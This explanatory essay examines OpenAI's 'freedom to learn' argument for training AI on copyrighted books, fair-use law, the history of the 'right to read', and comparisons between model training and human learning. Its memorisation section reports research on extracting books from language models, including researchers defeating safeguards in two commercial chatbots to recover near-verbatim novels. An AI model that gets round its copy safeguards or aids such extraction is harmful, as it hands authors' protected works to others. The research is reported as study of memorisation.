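# The "freedom to learn" argument for training AI on copyrighted works

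## What did OpenAI claim and ask for under the name "freedom to learn"?

The "freedom to learn" argument is that AI developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission, because training is a way of learning from a work and nobody needs permission to learn. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the argument this name in March 2025, when it advised the Trump administration on national AI policy. Many authors, publishers and artists reject it because they think a company that copies millions of works to build a commercial product should pay for them. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft are still defending a group of copyright suits in New York by arguing that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them.

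### Reading, copying and training

US copyright law gives the owner of a work a few exclusive rights, chiefly the right to copy it, but also the rights to adapt it, distribute it, and perform or display it publicly. Reading is not one of these rights, so a person who borrows a novel from a library and studies how its author builds suspense needs nobody's consent. The idea–expression distinction widens this freedom because copyright protects an author's wording and form, not the facts, ideas or methods in the work. A newspaper that uncovers a scandal cannot use copyright to stop its rivals from reporting the same facts in their own words.

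Some copying is free as well. Section 107 of the Copyright Act permits "fair use", and a court deciding whether a use is fair weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work (courts protect fiction more strongly than factual writing);
3. how much of the work the user took, relative to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

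Under the first factor, courts favour transformative use, which means copying for a further purpose or with a different character from the original. Even copying an entire work can be transformative. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for writers who want their work to circulate widely, points out that fair use has long allowed search engines and text-mining projects to make full copies without a licence.

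Training a language model involves copying from the start. The developer gathers copies of web pages, books and articles, and software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a run of tokens from one of the works, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then calculates the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The error is about 0.7 when *p* is one half, and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The software shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, then moves on to the next stretch of text. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025), a submission by a law professor at Emory University, reports that Meta's Llama 3 model was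 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Training a model on a book requires copying it, whereas a person can learn from a book without making a copy. The rule that people are free to learn therefore does not by itself settle whether developers are free to train. Developers must also show that the copying was fair use, which is why the copyright section of OpenAI's submission is mostly about fair use, despite its references to learning.

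### Two freedoms under one name

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up an AI Action Plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked for comments. It received 8,755, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI submitted a fifteen-page comment on 13 March, signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. The comment uses the theme of freedom throughout. Lehane (2025) proposes a "freedom to innovate", meaning relief from state AI laws, and a "freedom of intelligence", meaning access to the benefits of advanced AI. Section 3 is titled "Copyright: Promoting the Freedom to Learn".

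In the summary of his proposals, Lehane writes that the government can "secure Americans' freedom to learn from AI" and can keep the country's lead over China by "preserving American AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material". He uses "freedom" only for the people and "ability" for the models. The link between the two is the claim that wider access to data will produce more powerful systems, which will in turn deliver more knowledge to the public. Even if that is true, as it may well be, an American's freedom to learn from a chatbot does not, without further argument, entitle the chatbot's maker to free books, just as a student's freedom to learn from a textbook does not entitle its publisher to free photographs.

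OpenAI makes the further argument in a single paragraph of section 3. It starts from the premise that fair use protects transformative uses. It then says that it trains its models "to not replicate works for consumption by the public", and that they instead "learn from the works and extract patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights". It concludes that training serves the aims of copyright, because the result is "wholly new and different" and does not erode the commercial value of the works.

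Most of these claims correspond to parts of copyright law. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, and patterns and linguistic structures, at least as OpenAI describes them, are on the unprotected side. Newness and difference bear on the first fair use factor, and commercial value bears on the fourth. OpenAI doesn't address the third factor, how much of a work is used, although developers commonly copy whole works. It also offers no evidence for its claim about commercial value. Its remark about replication describes only what it trains its models to do, and a model can fail to do what it was trained to do.

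Section 3 does not compare a model with a human reader. OpenAI had made that comparison two months earlier in its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), dated 13 January. One of the Blueprint's proposals is to ensure that AI can "learn from universal, publicly available information, just like humans do", while protecting creators from unauthorised digital replicas. Lehane describes the March copyright proposals as updates to the Blueprint, but section 3 omits both the comparison with humans and the protection against replicas. It also replaces "publicly available information" with "copyrighted material", which is the franker term because a page that anyone can open in a browser is usually under copyright.

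The full freedom-to-learn argument draws on both documents. The Blueprint supplies the premise that models should be free to learn as people are, and the submission supplies the legal case that their kind of learning is fair use. The legal case could succeed even if the comparison between models and people failed, because a court can find that copying was transformative without deciding that a machine learns as a person does.

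### What OpenAI asked the government to do

Section 3 closes with four requests:

- Influence the international debate about AI and copyright, and keep "less innovative countries" from applying their own rules to American companies.
- Assess how much data American firms can obtain, and whether other countries are restricting it.
- Encourage more access to data that the government holds or supports, which OpenAI considers particularly important if copyright rules tighten.
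- Monitor policy debates and lawsuits at home, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

A campaign by rights holders helps explain the request about other countries. According to the trade publication Complete Music Update, they have been urging governments to adopt market-access rules. Under these rules, a model trained in a permissive country would still have to comply with British copyright law, for example, before it could be sold in Britain. If such rules spread, winning in American courts would not guarantee that OpenAI could sell its models abroad. OpenAI also objects to the European Union's exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) because rights holders can opt out of it. It objects to the similar scheme that the British government favored at the time, too.

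Complete Music Update interprets OpenAI's request about lawsuits as asking the president to intervene if the courts seem likely to rule against fair use. The Justice Department did enter the New York litigation in September 2026, in support of fair use (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*).

Several news outlets reported a larger demand. Engadget's headline was *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*, and Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, likewise wrote that the company wanted a clear copyright exemption. According to CJR's *The Battle over AI and Copyright Enters a New Phase* (2025), OpenAI and Google both endorsed "the codification of a right" to train on publicly available data. Neowin's *OpenAI wants the US government to establish 'fair use' protections* also reported that OpenAI asked the government to "codify"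 fair use for training.

None of the four requests matches these reports. OpenAI's position is that existing law already covers training, and it wants the government to help defend that reading. In a footnote to its proposal on state AI laws, OpenAI acknowledges that overriding them will take an act of Congress, but the copyright section has no such footnote. The reports do have some basis. In a list of China's strategic advantages, Lehane places the United States among the democracies "that do not clearly protect AI training by statute", which strongly suggests a wish for such a statute. But "exemption" is a poor word for what OpenAI requested, because it implies that training would otherwise infringe, which is the point in dispute.

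Other contributors did ask for legislation. Authors Alliance wanted Congress to add AI training to the examples of fair use in section 107 and to create separate exceptions or safe harbours for it. The group was confident that courts would eventually find training fair, but feared that years of litigation would first scare off small companies and academic researchers. It also thought that a product that reproduces whole creative works verbatim might go too far. Sag treated legislation as a fallback to have ready in case the courts rejected fair use, and saw no way for an agency or the president to provide it without Congress.

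Unlike OpenAI, Sag rests the case on non-expressive use, which means copying a work for a machine to process without conveying its protected expression to a human audience. On this view, training belongs with plagiarism detection and the searching of digitised libraries, and nobody has had to defend a plagiarism detector by showing that it learns like a student. Google (2025), in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology*, stayed closer to OpenAI's vocabulary. It asked for access to data for "fair learning" and praised both fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, partly on the practical ground that they spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data holders.

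### The race with China

OpenAI's most quoted sentence on copyright is about national security. OpenAI argues that Chinese developers will have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted works, and that this data will improve their models. If American companies lose fair use, it says, "the race for AI is effectively over". Lehane calls this "copyright arbitrage". He argues that China is unlikely to respect democracies' copyright rules when it trains its systems, so strict rules would handicap American laboratories and do little to protect authors. He cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released, as evidence that the American lead was narrow.

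The weak step is the assumption that American companies would have no access without fair use. They could buy licences, which section 3 does not mention. Sag does discuss licensing, but calls it "a fantasy" at the scale of the leading models. He estimates that the *New York Times* would need about 158,500 years to print 15 trillion tokens. Publishers reply that a market already exists. The News/Media Alliance's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) counts more than 100 publicly reported deals between AI companies and rights holders. These deals show that developers will pay for well-kept archives, but not how anyone would clear the rights to trillions of tokens held by millions of owners.

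Sag also warns that a defeat in court would drive training abroad. Companies could train in Japan, Singapore or Israel and then serve American customers from there, or bring the finished model home, because in his view a trained model is generally neither a copy of its training data nor a derivative work. He offers this as a reason to protect fair use, but it also counts against OpenAI's prediction. If American companies can move their training to Singapore, they keep their access to data even though the training no longer happens in the United States. Even if OpenAI were right about the race, that would show that American developers need access to copyrighted works. It wouldn't settle whether that access should be free, since Congress could grant it and require payment.

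Within days, the News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,200 publishers, replied that the China argument "wrongly suggests that American AI cannot compete without violating our laws". It added that publishers should no more subsidise AI models than cloud providers should give away computing power. The Alliance did not want a new statute. It held that current copyright law was sufficient and that the courts should apply it. OpenAI's four requests imply a similar position, but the two sides disagreed about what the current law means. Both also opposed opt-out schemes, OpenAI because rights holders might withdraw their works, and the Alliance because developers ignore opt-out notices and small publishers cannot police them.

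Newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, which was already suing OpenAI, took a sharper tone. More than 60 of its dailies planned to print the same editorial, according to Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025). The editorial responds to the appeal to patriotism by arguing that protecting owners' rights in their work is "precisely what distinguishes the United States from communist China". The Independent Journal version also mocks OpenAI for listing the printing press among the inventions that expanded "freedom of learning and knowledge", replying that printing presses carried reporters' work to the public and did not steal it.

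TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump* reports that more than 400 actors, directors and musicians sent the White House an open letter before the 15 March deadline. The letter, which appears in No Film School's *400+ Hollywood Filmmakers Fight Back Against AI Copyright Rules*, accuses Google and OpenAI of seeking "a special government exemption" despite their wealth. The signatories deny that access to films and music is a matter of national security, and tell AI companies to do "what the law requires" and negotiate licences. This assumes that training is not fair use, which is the question in dispute, because fair use requires no licence. CBS News' *Hundreds of actors and Hollywood insiders sign open letter* also quotes their charge that the two companies recommended removing "all legal protections" that copyright offers against AI training, but neither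 company recommended this in its submission.

OpenAI's own document gave critics better material. In it, Lehane asks for continued access to copyrighted works, but he also complains that the Chinese Communist Party regards violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", and he wants security rules to guard against the theft of American model weights (the files that hold a model's parameters). These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because training violates nobody's rights if it is fair use, whereas stealing a company's files plainly does. But OpenAI also presents China's training on copyrighted works as a failure to respect intellectual property, and then asks that American companies not be left without the same data. Only the claim that such training is lawful in America separates the two cases, and the courts had not yet settled that question in March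 2025.

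## Where does the idea of a right to read come from, and did it ever cover machines?

For most of the history of copyright, people could read freely without a legislature granting them a right to do so. Grimmelmann (2015), in *Copyright for Literate Robots*, explains that reading a printed book makes no new copy of it, so readers didn't infringe the owner's exclusive rights.

Computers upset this arrangement because they have to copy a text into working memory to display it. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), a federal appeals court held that loading a program into memory makes a copy, which can infringe. If the same is true of an essay, everyone who reads one on a screen needs either the owner's permission or a defence such as fair use. Another appeals court softened the rule in 2008 for data that stayed in memory for only 1.2 seconds, but a page usually stays there longer while someone reads it.

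### Readers' rights in the 1990s

Litman (1994) argued in *The Exclusive Right to Read* that if loading a work into memory counts as reproduction, then ordinary people reproduce a digital work every time they read or view it. Her title plays on "exclusive rights," the statute's term for an owner's powers, and suggests that owners were about to gain one over reading. *The Right to Read*, a post about the history of the phrase on the blog The Late Age of Print, credits her with introducing the idea. She was defending readers, and the libraries that serve them, against copyright owners. In *Copyright Law and Electronic Access to Information*, she warned that proposals to strengthen owners' control over digital networks would stifle libraries' use of the internet.

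*A Right to Read Anonymously* (Cohen, 1996) is about surveillance. Publishers were planning "copyright management" software that could report each time a customer opened an essay, and charge separately for browsing it, printing it or copying out an extract. Cohen defended the individual reader's freedom to do these things unobserved. She opposed a bill in Congress that would have penalised people for tampering with the software, as well as the copyright owners who wanted the records. She could draw on librarians' long tradition of keeping their patrons' reading private. Carver (2015), in *The Right to Read Anonymously*, cites the American Library Association's 1953 Freedom to Read statement as an example of that tradition. Cohen did not argue that reading should be free of charge, and suggested that publishers could collect their fees through anonymous digital cash.

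A year later the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman published *The Right to Read*, a short story about where such systems might lead. In 2047, a student risks prison by lending a classmate his computer, because she might read his books and each book reports its reader to an office called Central Licensing. Stallman defends the freedom to read and to lend against publishers, software companies and the governments that back them. In notes he added later, he cites Amazon's remote deletion of thousands of copies of Orwell's *1984* from customers' e-readers in 2009. Unlike Cohen, he objects to the price of reading, and his student eventually learns that people could once read journals in a library without paying.

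In all three works the reader is a person. The computer turns reading into copying or is used to spy on the reader, and none of the three authors was asking for it to have rights. In *Brains and Other Paraphernalia of the Digital Age*, the copyright scholar Nimmer (1996) even excluded machines, apparently as a joke, with an opening notice that licenses buyers of the journal to read his article "provided that they are human beings".

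### The free-expression ground

Cohen gave the right to read a constitutional basis. She argued that people can speak only if they have something to say, and that whatever they say responds to things they have heard and read. A government that protected speech but monitored reading would therefore discourage people from forming the opinions they might later express. The Supreme Court had already gone some way towards this view. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a rule that made people notify the post office if they wanted to receive mail classed as communist propaganda, reasoning that many would be afraid to ask. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that a state could not punish someone for keeping obscene material at home. In a 1982 case about school libraries, three justices described the right to receive ideas as a precondition for using one's own right to speak.

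Cohen also limited this right to material from a willing speaker, and she left open whether anyone can demand access to a particular work. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a reader who invokes it against a publisher must show some state involvement.

The Supreme Court has since limited such arguments in copyright cases. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), it upheld a law that lengthened copyright terms by twenty years, reasoning that copyright already protects free speech through the idea–expression distinction and fair use. Judges normally need not add a further test if Congress leaves the traditional contours of copyright alone. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the Court applied the same reasoning to a law that restored copyright in foreign works that Americans had been free to use. A developer who appeals to free expression will therefore usually still have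 to rely on fair use. The appeal may still help, because it gives a court a reason to interpret both safeguards generously.

It is also unclear who would hold a right to read when the reader is a machine. The model is the least plausible candidate, because it is not a legal person and no court has given a model a right to receive information. Cohen's case also depends on the harm that surveillance does to a person's thinking, and on the fear that stops people from asking for unpopular books.

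The developer has a better claim, since companies do have speech rights and could argue that they gather information to produce more of it. Cohen discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar John Robertson, who proposed that researchers have a right to the information they need because the public has a right to learn the results. Cohen was persuaded by a critic, Gary Francione, who saw no good reason to single out science. OpenAI argues for its own access to books from the public's freedom to learn from AI, which has the same structure as Robertson's argument and is open to the same objection.

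A chatbot's users have the strongest claim to a right to read, because they are people seeking information. That right would matter a great deal if a government banned chatbots or kept lists of what people asked them. But it only protects users' access to what the chatbot's maker is willing to tell them, and doesn't give the maker access to other people's books.

### From reading to mining

Scientists made the most direct attempt to extend the right to read to computers. Peter Murray-Rust, a chemist at Cambridge, campaigned in the 2010s under the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine". Text mining means running software over many documents to extract facts or patterns, such as every melting point reported in a thousand chemistry papers. Murray-Rust objected that university libraries had already paid for their journals, but publishers wanted to decide separately whether researchers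 could run software on articles they were free to read one by one.

In the slogan, the right belongs to the researcher, and the computer is a tool for exercising it rather than a reader with rights of its own. The slogan also depends on the researcher having lawful access, so it doesn't support a developer who trains on pirated books. In Murray-Rust's field, mining produces a table of facts that nobody could mistake for the articles.

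American courts reached a similar result without mentioning a right to read. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a video game company copied three of Sega's games to work out how they communicated with Sega's console. Its own games contained only trivial excerpts from Sega's. The court held that the copying was fair use because it was the only way to access the unprotected ideas and functions in the software.

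Sag has argued since 2009 that such cases rest on the principle of non-expressive use. In his view, if no audience receives the author's expression, the author has lost nothing that copyright was meant to protect. In a passage from the 2009 article that Grimmelmann quotes, Sag concludes that the law should not treat such copying as infringement at all.

The theory fits two rulings about the mass scanning of library books. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), university libraries had pooled millions of scans and let people search them for words. The appeals court ruled that this was fair use, noting no evidence that authors write to enable text searches. The authors feared that hackers would steal the scans, but the court dismissed this risk as speculative, although the libraries kept at least four copies of the scanned collection.

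*Authors Guild v. Google* went further, because Google showed its users short snippets of the books. The trial court reasoned that Google Books "is not a tool to be used to read books". On appeal in 2015, Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had introduced the concept of transformative use, judged Google's copying of whole works by how much it made "accessible to a public for which it may serve as a competing substitute". By that reasoning, the third fair use factor, which concerns how much of a work is used, does not count against a developer who copies whole works if its system doesn't show the text to the public.

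Neither ruling gave computers a right to read. Both courts considered what reached people, which was search results and snippets. A language model produces whole essays and stories, so the theory can cover its training only if those outputs do not contain protected expression from the works it was trained on.

Sag accepts this limit. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably writes new stories close to Rowling's characters, settings, plots and wording. He writes that it would be "extraordinarily artificial" to ignore those stories when judging the copying that made them possible. He thinks ordinary language models are different because developers train them on enormous and varied collections, and because most known cases of regurgitation come from abnormal prompting. This is a claim about how models behave, so evidence about their output could undermine it.

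### Literate robots and fair learning

Grimmelmann thought the courts had decided these cases correctly, but was uneasy about where they led. They had produced a "two-tracked copyright law", in which human readers get close scrutiny and machines get a fast track to fair use. A scholar needs no permission to run software over a million books, but has to pay to read a few of them closely. The rule also favors large-scale copying. Courts had found that one company infringed copyright by relaying radio broadcasts to people over the telephone, but that another could lawfully record some 1,400 television and radio stations for a searchable database.

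Some of his worries were about what the machines would do. He observed that if non-expressive copying is always fair, spammers are allowed to recycle copyrighted prose to fool spam filters. He also asked, with heavy caveats, who had decided to give AI researchers "free rein over humanity's complete creative output", given that a superintelligent system might be dangerous.

The law has become less lopsided since Grimmelmann wrote. An appeals court later rejected the fair use ruling on the database of broadcasts, in *Fox News v. TVEyes*. Grimmelmann had already noticed that the real boundary lay between uses that involve only machines and uses that also involve people. His oldest example is the player piano. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls that drive these pianos did not infringe, because no person could read them as music. Congress changed the law the following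 year because the rolls produced music for people to hear. The parameters of a language model are just as unreadable and also produce something for people, but a piano roll stores one tune to play it back, and developers don't build language models for that purpose.

Lemley and Casey wrote *Fair Learning* (2021) when machine learning had become the main reason for mass copying. Older text-mining tools followed rules written by engineers, whereas the newer systems worked out their own rules from examples. Lemley and Casey feared that courts would be less sympathetic to these "robot learners" because developers copy entire works, usually for profit, and often without producing new creative work that a court could call transformative. Judges might see the developers as free riders.

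Their case for allowing the copying is partly practical. They argue that larger and more varied training sets make AI systems safer and less biased. Face recognition, for example, performs worse on small racial groups when it is trained on few pictures of them. They also think licensing is unworkable at this scale, so giving copyright owners a right to refuse would prevent the training without earning the owners anything. Only companies that had already collected the data for other purposes, such as Google or Facebook, could then compete.

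Lemley and Casey consider their argument about purpose perhaps their strongest. A self-driving car developer copies a photograph because it shows a stop sign, and has no interest in the photographer's choice of light or framing. They propose that courts ask, under the first two fair use factors, whether a defendant copied a work to take its expression or only to access the ideas, facts and functions in it.

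Lemley and Casey want this rule for people as well, which makes their proposal a partial answer to Grimmelmann. One of their examples is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a case about company scientists who photocopied journal articles because they needed the ideas in them. In 1994 the court found that the copying was not fair use, even though the learners were human and nobody doubted that they were learning. That makes the case an awkward precedent for the freedom-to-learn argument. If people have no general freedom to copy in order to learn, a developer cannot claim one by comparison with them. Lemley and Casey are proposing to change the law, not just to apply it to machines.

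The proposal also has limits, which its supporters in industry tend to leave out. Lemley and Casey say that training should "generally" be allowed, but they think it reasonable for a developer to buy a licence when someone sells a ready-made database. They call the question "much tougher" when the aim of the learning is to copy expression, as when a developer trains a system to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande.

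This last limit was easier to apply in 2021. A stop-sign detector has one purpose, and it has nothing to do with photography as an art. Lemley and Casey thought that most systems were like this, including those trained on text to learn how people ordinarily put words together. But developers train a general-purpose chatbot both to explain tax law and to write a sonnet or a thriller. For the thriller, the training text is useful partly because of how its author handles suspense. Much of that is technique, which copyright leaves free, but the purpose test is harder to apply here than it is to stop-sign detectors.

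### Like a reader, or no reader at all

People often merge two arguments for unlicensed training that appear in this history. One is that a model learns as a reader does, so its developer should need no more permission than a reader. The other is that a model does not read at all, because no person receives the author's expression while a computer processes the text. Lemley and Casey use both. They write that machine-learning systems tackle problems "in much the same way humans do", and then base their case on the claim that these systems have little to do with expression.

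The comparison with readers owes its appeal to the tradition of Litman, Cohen and Stallman, but it also implies a reader's obligations. Readers have to get their books from someone, usually by buying or borrowing them, and they can infringe copyright by copying from memory. Grimmelmann cites a 1924 case in which a judge held that a defendant could be liable for copying a song without realising it, because it was no excuse that "his memory has played him a trick".

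The claim that machines do not read comes from *Sega*, Sag and the Google Books case. Unlike the comparison with readers, it explains why a developer may make copies. It is weakest when applied to a model's output. A person who studies a novelist's sentences for their style is still a reader, and nobody objects. If a developer says its model was trained to do the same thing, the comparison with readers becomes more convincing, but it is harder to maintain that the copying had nothing to do with the author's expression.

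## Is training a model enough like a person learning?

### Learning and copying

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* contains the best-known official rejection of the comparison with human learning. The Office, which advises Congress, released a pre-publication version on 9 May 2025 and said it expected no substantive changes in the final version (Price, 2025, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Prepublication Version of Report*). The Office accepts that training a model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", which helps developers, but it rejects the argument that training is transformative because it resembles human learning.

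Its first reason is that people have no general freedom to copy works in order to learn from them. A student has to buy or borrow books, and can't copy every book in a library for her education. Brauneis (2025) likewise argues in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* that fair use gives no blanket immunity for copying works to educate human authors, even though they typically don't go on to write anything substantially similar to those works.

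A student who borrows or buys a thousand novels to learn from them makes no copies. If she photocopies them all to keep, her wish to learn doesn't excuse the copying. A developer that buys and scans the same novels has paid for access, as the student might, but it has also made copies, so it must rely on fair use. A developer that downloads them from a pirate site must also rely on fair use, and it hasn't paid for access.

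OpenAI acknowledges in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a pirate site. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the Class Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of downloading millions of books without paying, and say it deleted the Library Genesis files in 2022 because of legal concerns. The plaintiffs are the Authors Guild and a group of novelists and other writers, including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin.

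OpenAI replies that the download and the training were a single use with a single purpose. When Google scanned millions of library books to build its search tool, the appeals court did not judge the scanning separately from the search tool. This is a serious argument, but it is about fair use and would work equally well even if training were nothing like learning.

The University of Akron's *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* argues that if developers may download any work because their models learn from it, then people should be able to do the same, since they certainly learn. A developer can answer that someone who downloads a novel to read it gets what the author was selling, whereas a developer only wants data about language. This answer is plausible, but it depends on training being different from reading.

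### What people and models remember

The U.S. Copyright Office also argues that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read, while training involves making perfect copies. This compares a reader's memory with the developer's dataset, which is where the perfect copies are. The nearest equivalent of a reader's memory is the model's parameters, which cannot hold the whole dataset. According to a comment the Office cites, the image generator Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while its training set contains around 80,000 gigabytes of images.

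A model can still memorise particular works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. (Lemley also co-wrote *Fair Learning*.) They took 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one about every ten characters. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

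That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Nothing in those books reached the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

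Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On average it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and some help at chapter breaks, the model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book. The researchers could recover less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* from any model they compared. Its author, Richard Kadrey, is one of the writers who sued Meta.

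Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025, using thirteen books that they chose mainly because Llama had memorised them. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. From the first Harry Potter novel they recovered:

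- 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3
- 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1

The researchers had to defeat safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that models given further training could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure counts matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37.

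The three figures from the New York litigation are much lower. All of them appear in OpenAI's motion, although the plaintiffs' side produced two of them.

| Who produced the figure | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 14 instances of verbatim or near-verbatim text from the plaintiffs' books (0.00007%) |
| The plaintiffs | 108 million conversations, overlapping with OpenAI's sample | 31 instances (0.00003%) |
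| The plaintiffs' expert | 5.3 million targeted prompts, almost all of which quoted a passage and asked for the next words | 0.53% succeeded; the longest passage was 1,899 words |

The conversation counts show that ordinary users almost never see text from the 212 books in the case. The longest of the 14 instances was 122 words. But few conversations are about these books, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their output. The counts are therefore poor evidence about what ChatGPT's parameters contain, though they are good evidence about ChatGPT as a product.

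The targeted prompts were a harder test. About 28,000 of them reproduced text, but the longest passage, from *A Game of Thrones*, was only 0.6% of the book. OpenAI adds that the expert's techniques don't work in ChatGPT. Nobody could use these results to read a novel, which matters for the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. Cooper points out that evidence that a model has memorised a text does not by itself show that its output could replace the book in the market.

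People memorise things too, but a memory in someone's head is not legally a copy, whereas a file of parameters can be. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that parameters are fixed numbers from which software can reproduce a memorised work, much as it reproduces a picture from a compressed image file. If so, anyone who downloads Llama 3.1 70B may also be copying *Harry Potter*. Ahmed and colleagues note that a German court has held that memorised works inside a model can be infringing copies, though the ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

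This objection is much stronger against particular models than against training in general. OpenAI explains that a model tends to memorise passages that recur in its training data, because it cannot distinguish a much-quoted paragraph from a common idiom. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates, and the amount varies between developers' models. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% and 6% from similarly sized models made by DeepSeek and Alibaba.

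### Scale and speed

Even a model that memorised nothing could write far faster than any person. Brauneis argues that copyright's exclusive rights presuppose limited human memory and cognition. On this view, the law could safely leave reading free because readers forget most of what they read and take months or years to write a book. Under the same rule, a machine without those limits may harm authors much more.

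The Class Plaintiffs argue that language models "are not children learning how to read and write", and say the damage has begun. They cite research that found a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books as AI-generated ones reached the top of the Kindle charts, and a 2025 post in which Tarun Gogineni, who led OpenAI's work on writing quality, said his "research mission" was to complete Martin's unfinished fantasy series with GPT models.

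OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, found no statistically significant difference between sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books and sales of books that OpenAI had not used in training. Both findings could be correct. Readers who want a Grisham thriller look for Grisham's name, so the plaintiffs may be the authors least likely to lose sales. A little-known romance writer whose readers will accept any competent romance is more vulnerable, and Leonard's comparison provides little evidence about such writers.

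The best reply to the objection is that authors may lose sales without having a legal claim. If a person studied Grisham's novels and then wrote fifty legal thrillers without copying his expression, Grisham would have no claim, however many readers he lost. OpenAI argues that the same rule should apply to books written with AI. Judges disagree about whether market dilution counts as harm. But the objection could still hold even if models learned exactly as people do, because their speed might be a good reason for Congress to regulate them differently.

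### Paying for access

Brauneis observes that human authors typically pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the copyrighted works they learn from. A library user, for example, may pay through taxes or tuition fees. Rights holders conclude that developers should also pay, and that they are able to.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, told the New York court in October 2026 that there are "robust" licensing markets for AI training. Its brief cites OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer, and Amazon's with the *New York Times*. It also cites deals between record companies and the AI firms Stability AI and Klay, and one by Princeton University Press. Some of the deals listed may not be about training. For example, the brief describes the one between Getty Images and the search company Perplexity only as an "image partnership".

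This list doesn't refute Sag's argument that licensing cannot cover trillions of tokens. OpenAI also argues that negotiating for any single work would cost far more than the value the work adds to the model.

But Sag's argument is weaker for books than for the web. If the books in Books3 average 100,000 words, the collection has about 27 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3. Commercial books also have identifiable publishers, and most of these books are for sale, so a developer could pay for its books even if it could never pay for everything else. The Class Plaintiffs add that OpenAI didn't need their books to build a general-purpose model. That is probably true of any particular novel, but a developer may still need some modern books.

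The comparison with readers also doesn't justify the licence fees that rights holders want for training. A reader who buys a novel pays for one copy and owes nothing more for learning from it, even if she becomes a rich novelist. If developers should pay as readers do, they owe only the price of a copy, which is trivial for most books. OpenAI argues that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular, because the fees are due only if training requires permission. To justify the fees, rights holders have to explain how training differs from reading, for instance in its scale.

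### Whose freedom is it?

A reader's freedom matters partly because of what reading does for the reader. Brauneis argues that processing a book is fundamentally different from experiencing one, because computers have no aesthetic reaction to the works they process and so cannot remember such reactions or act on them.

Defenders can reply that the freedom belongs to the developer, not the model. Legally, anyone may use the ideas and facts in a book, whether or not they enjoyed it. A linguist may use a computer to count the commas in a thriller without following the plot. Developers can claim the same freedom, but, as with the student at the photocopier, it doesn't automatically cover the copying.

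Brauneis's observation helps developers in one respect. Novelists earn their living from people who want to enjoy a story. A machine that can't enjoy a story was never one of those potential customers, so training a model on a novel doesn't replace anyone's reading of it.

### The dilemma about purpose

The argument is hard to combine with the claim that training is a transformative use. Authors publish books for people to enjoy and learn from. If a model learns from a book as a reader does, the developer is using the book for something close to its ordinary purpose, which makes the use look less transformative. If training isn't like reading, its purpose is clearly different, but then the right to read offers little support for it.

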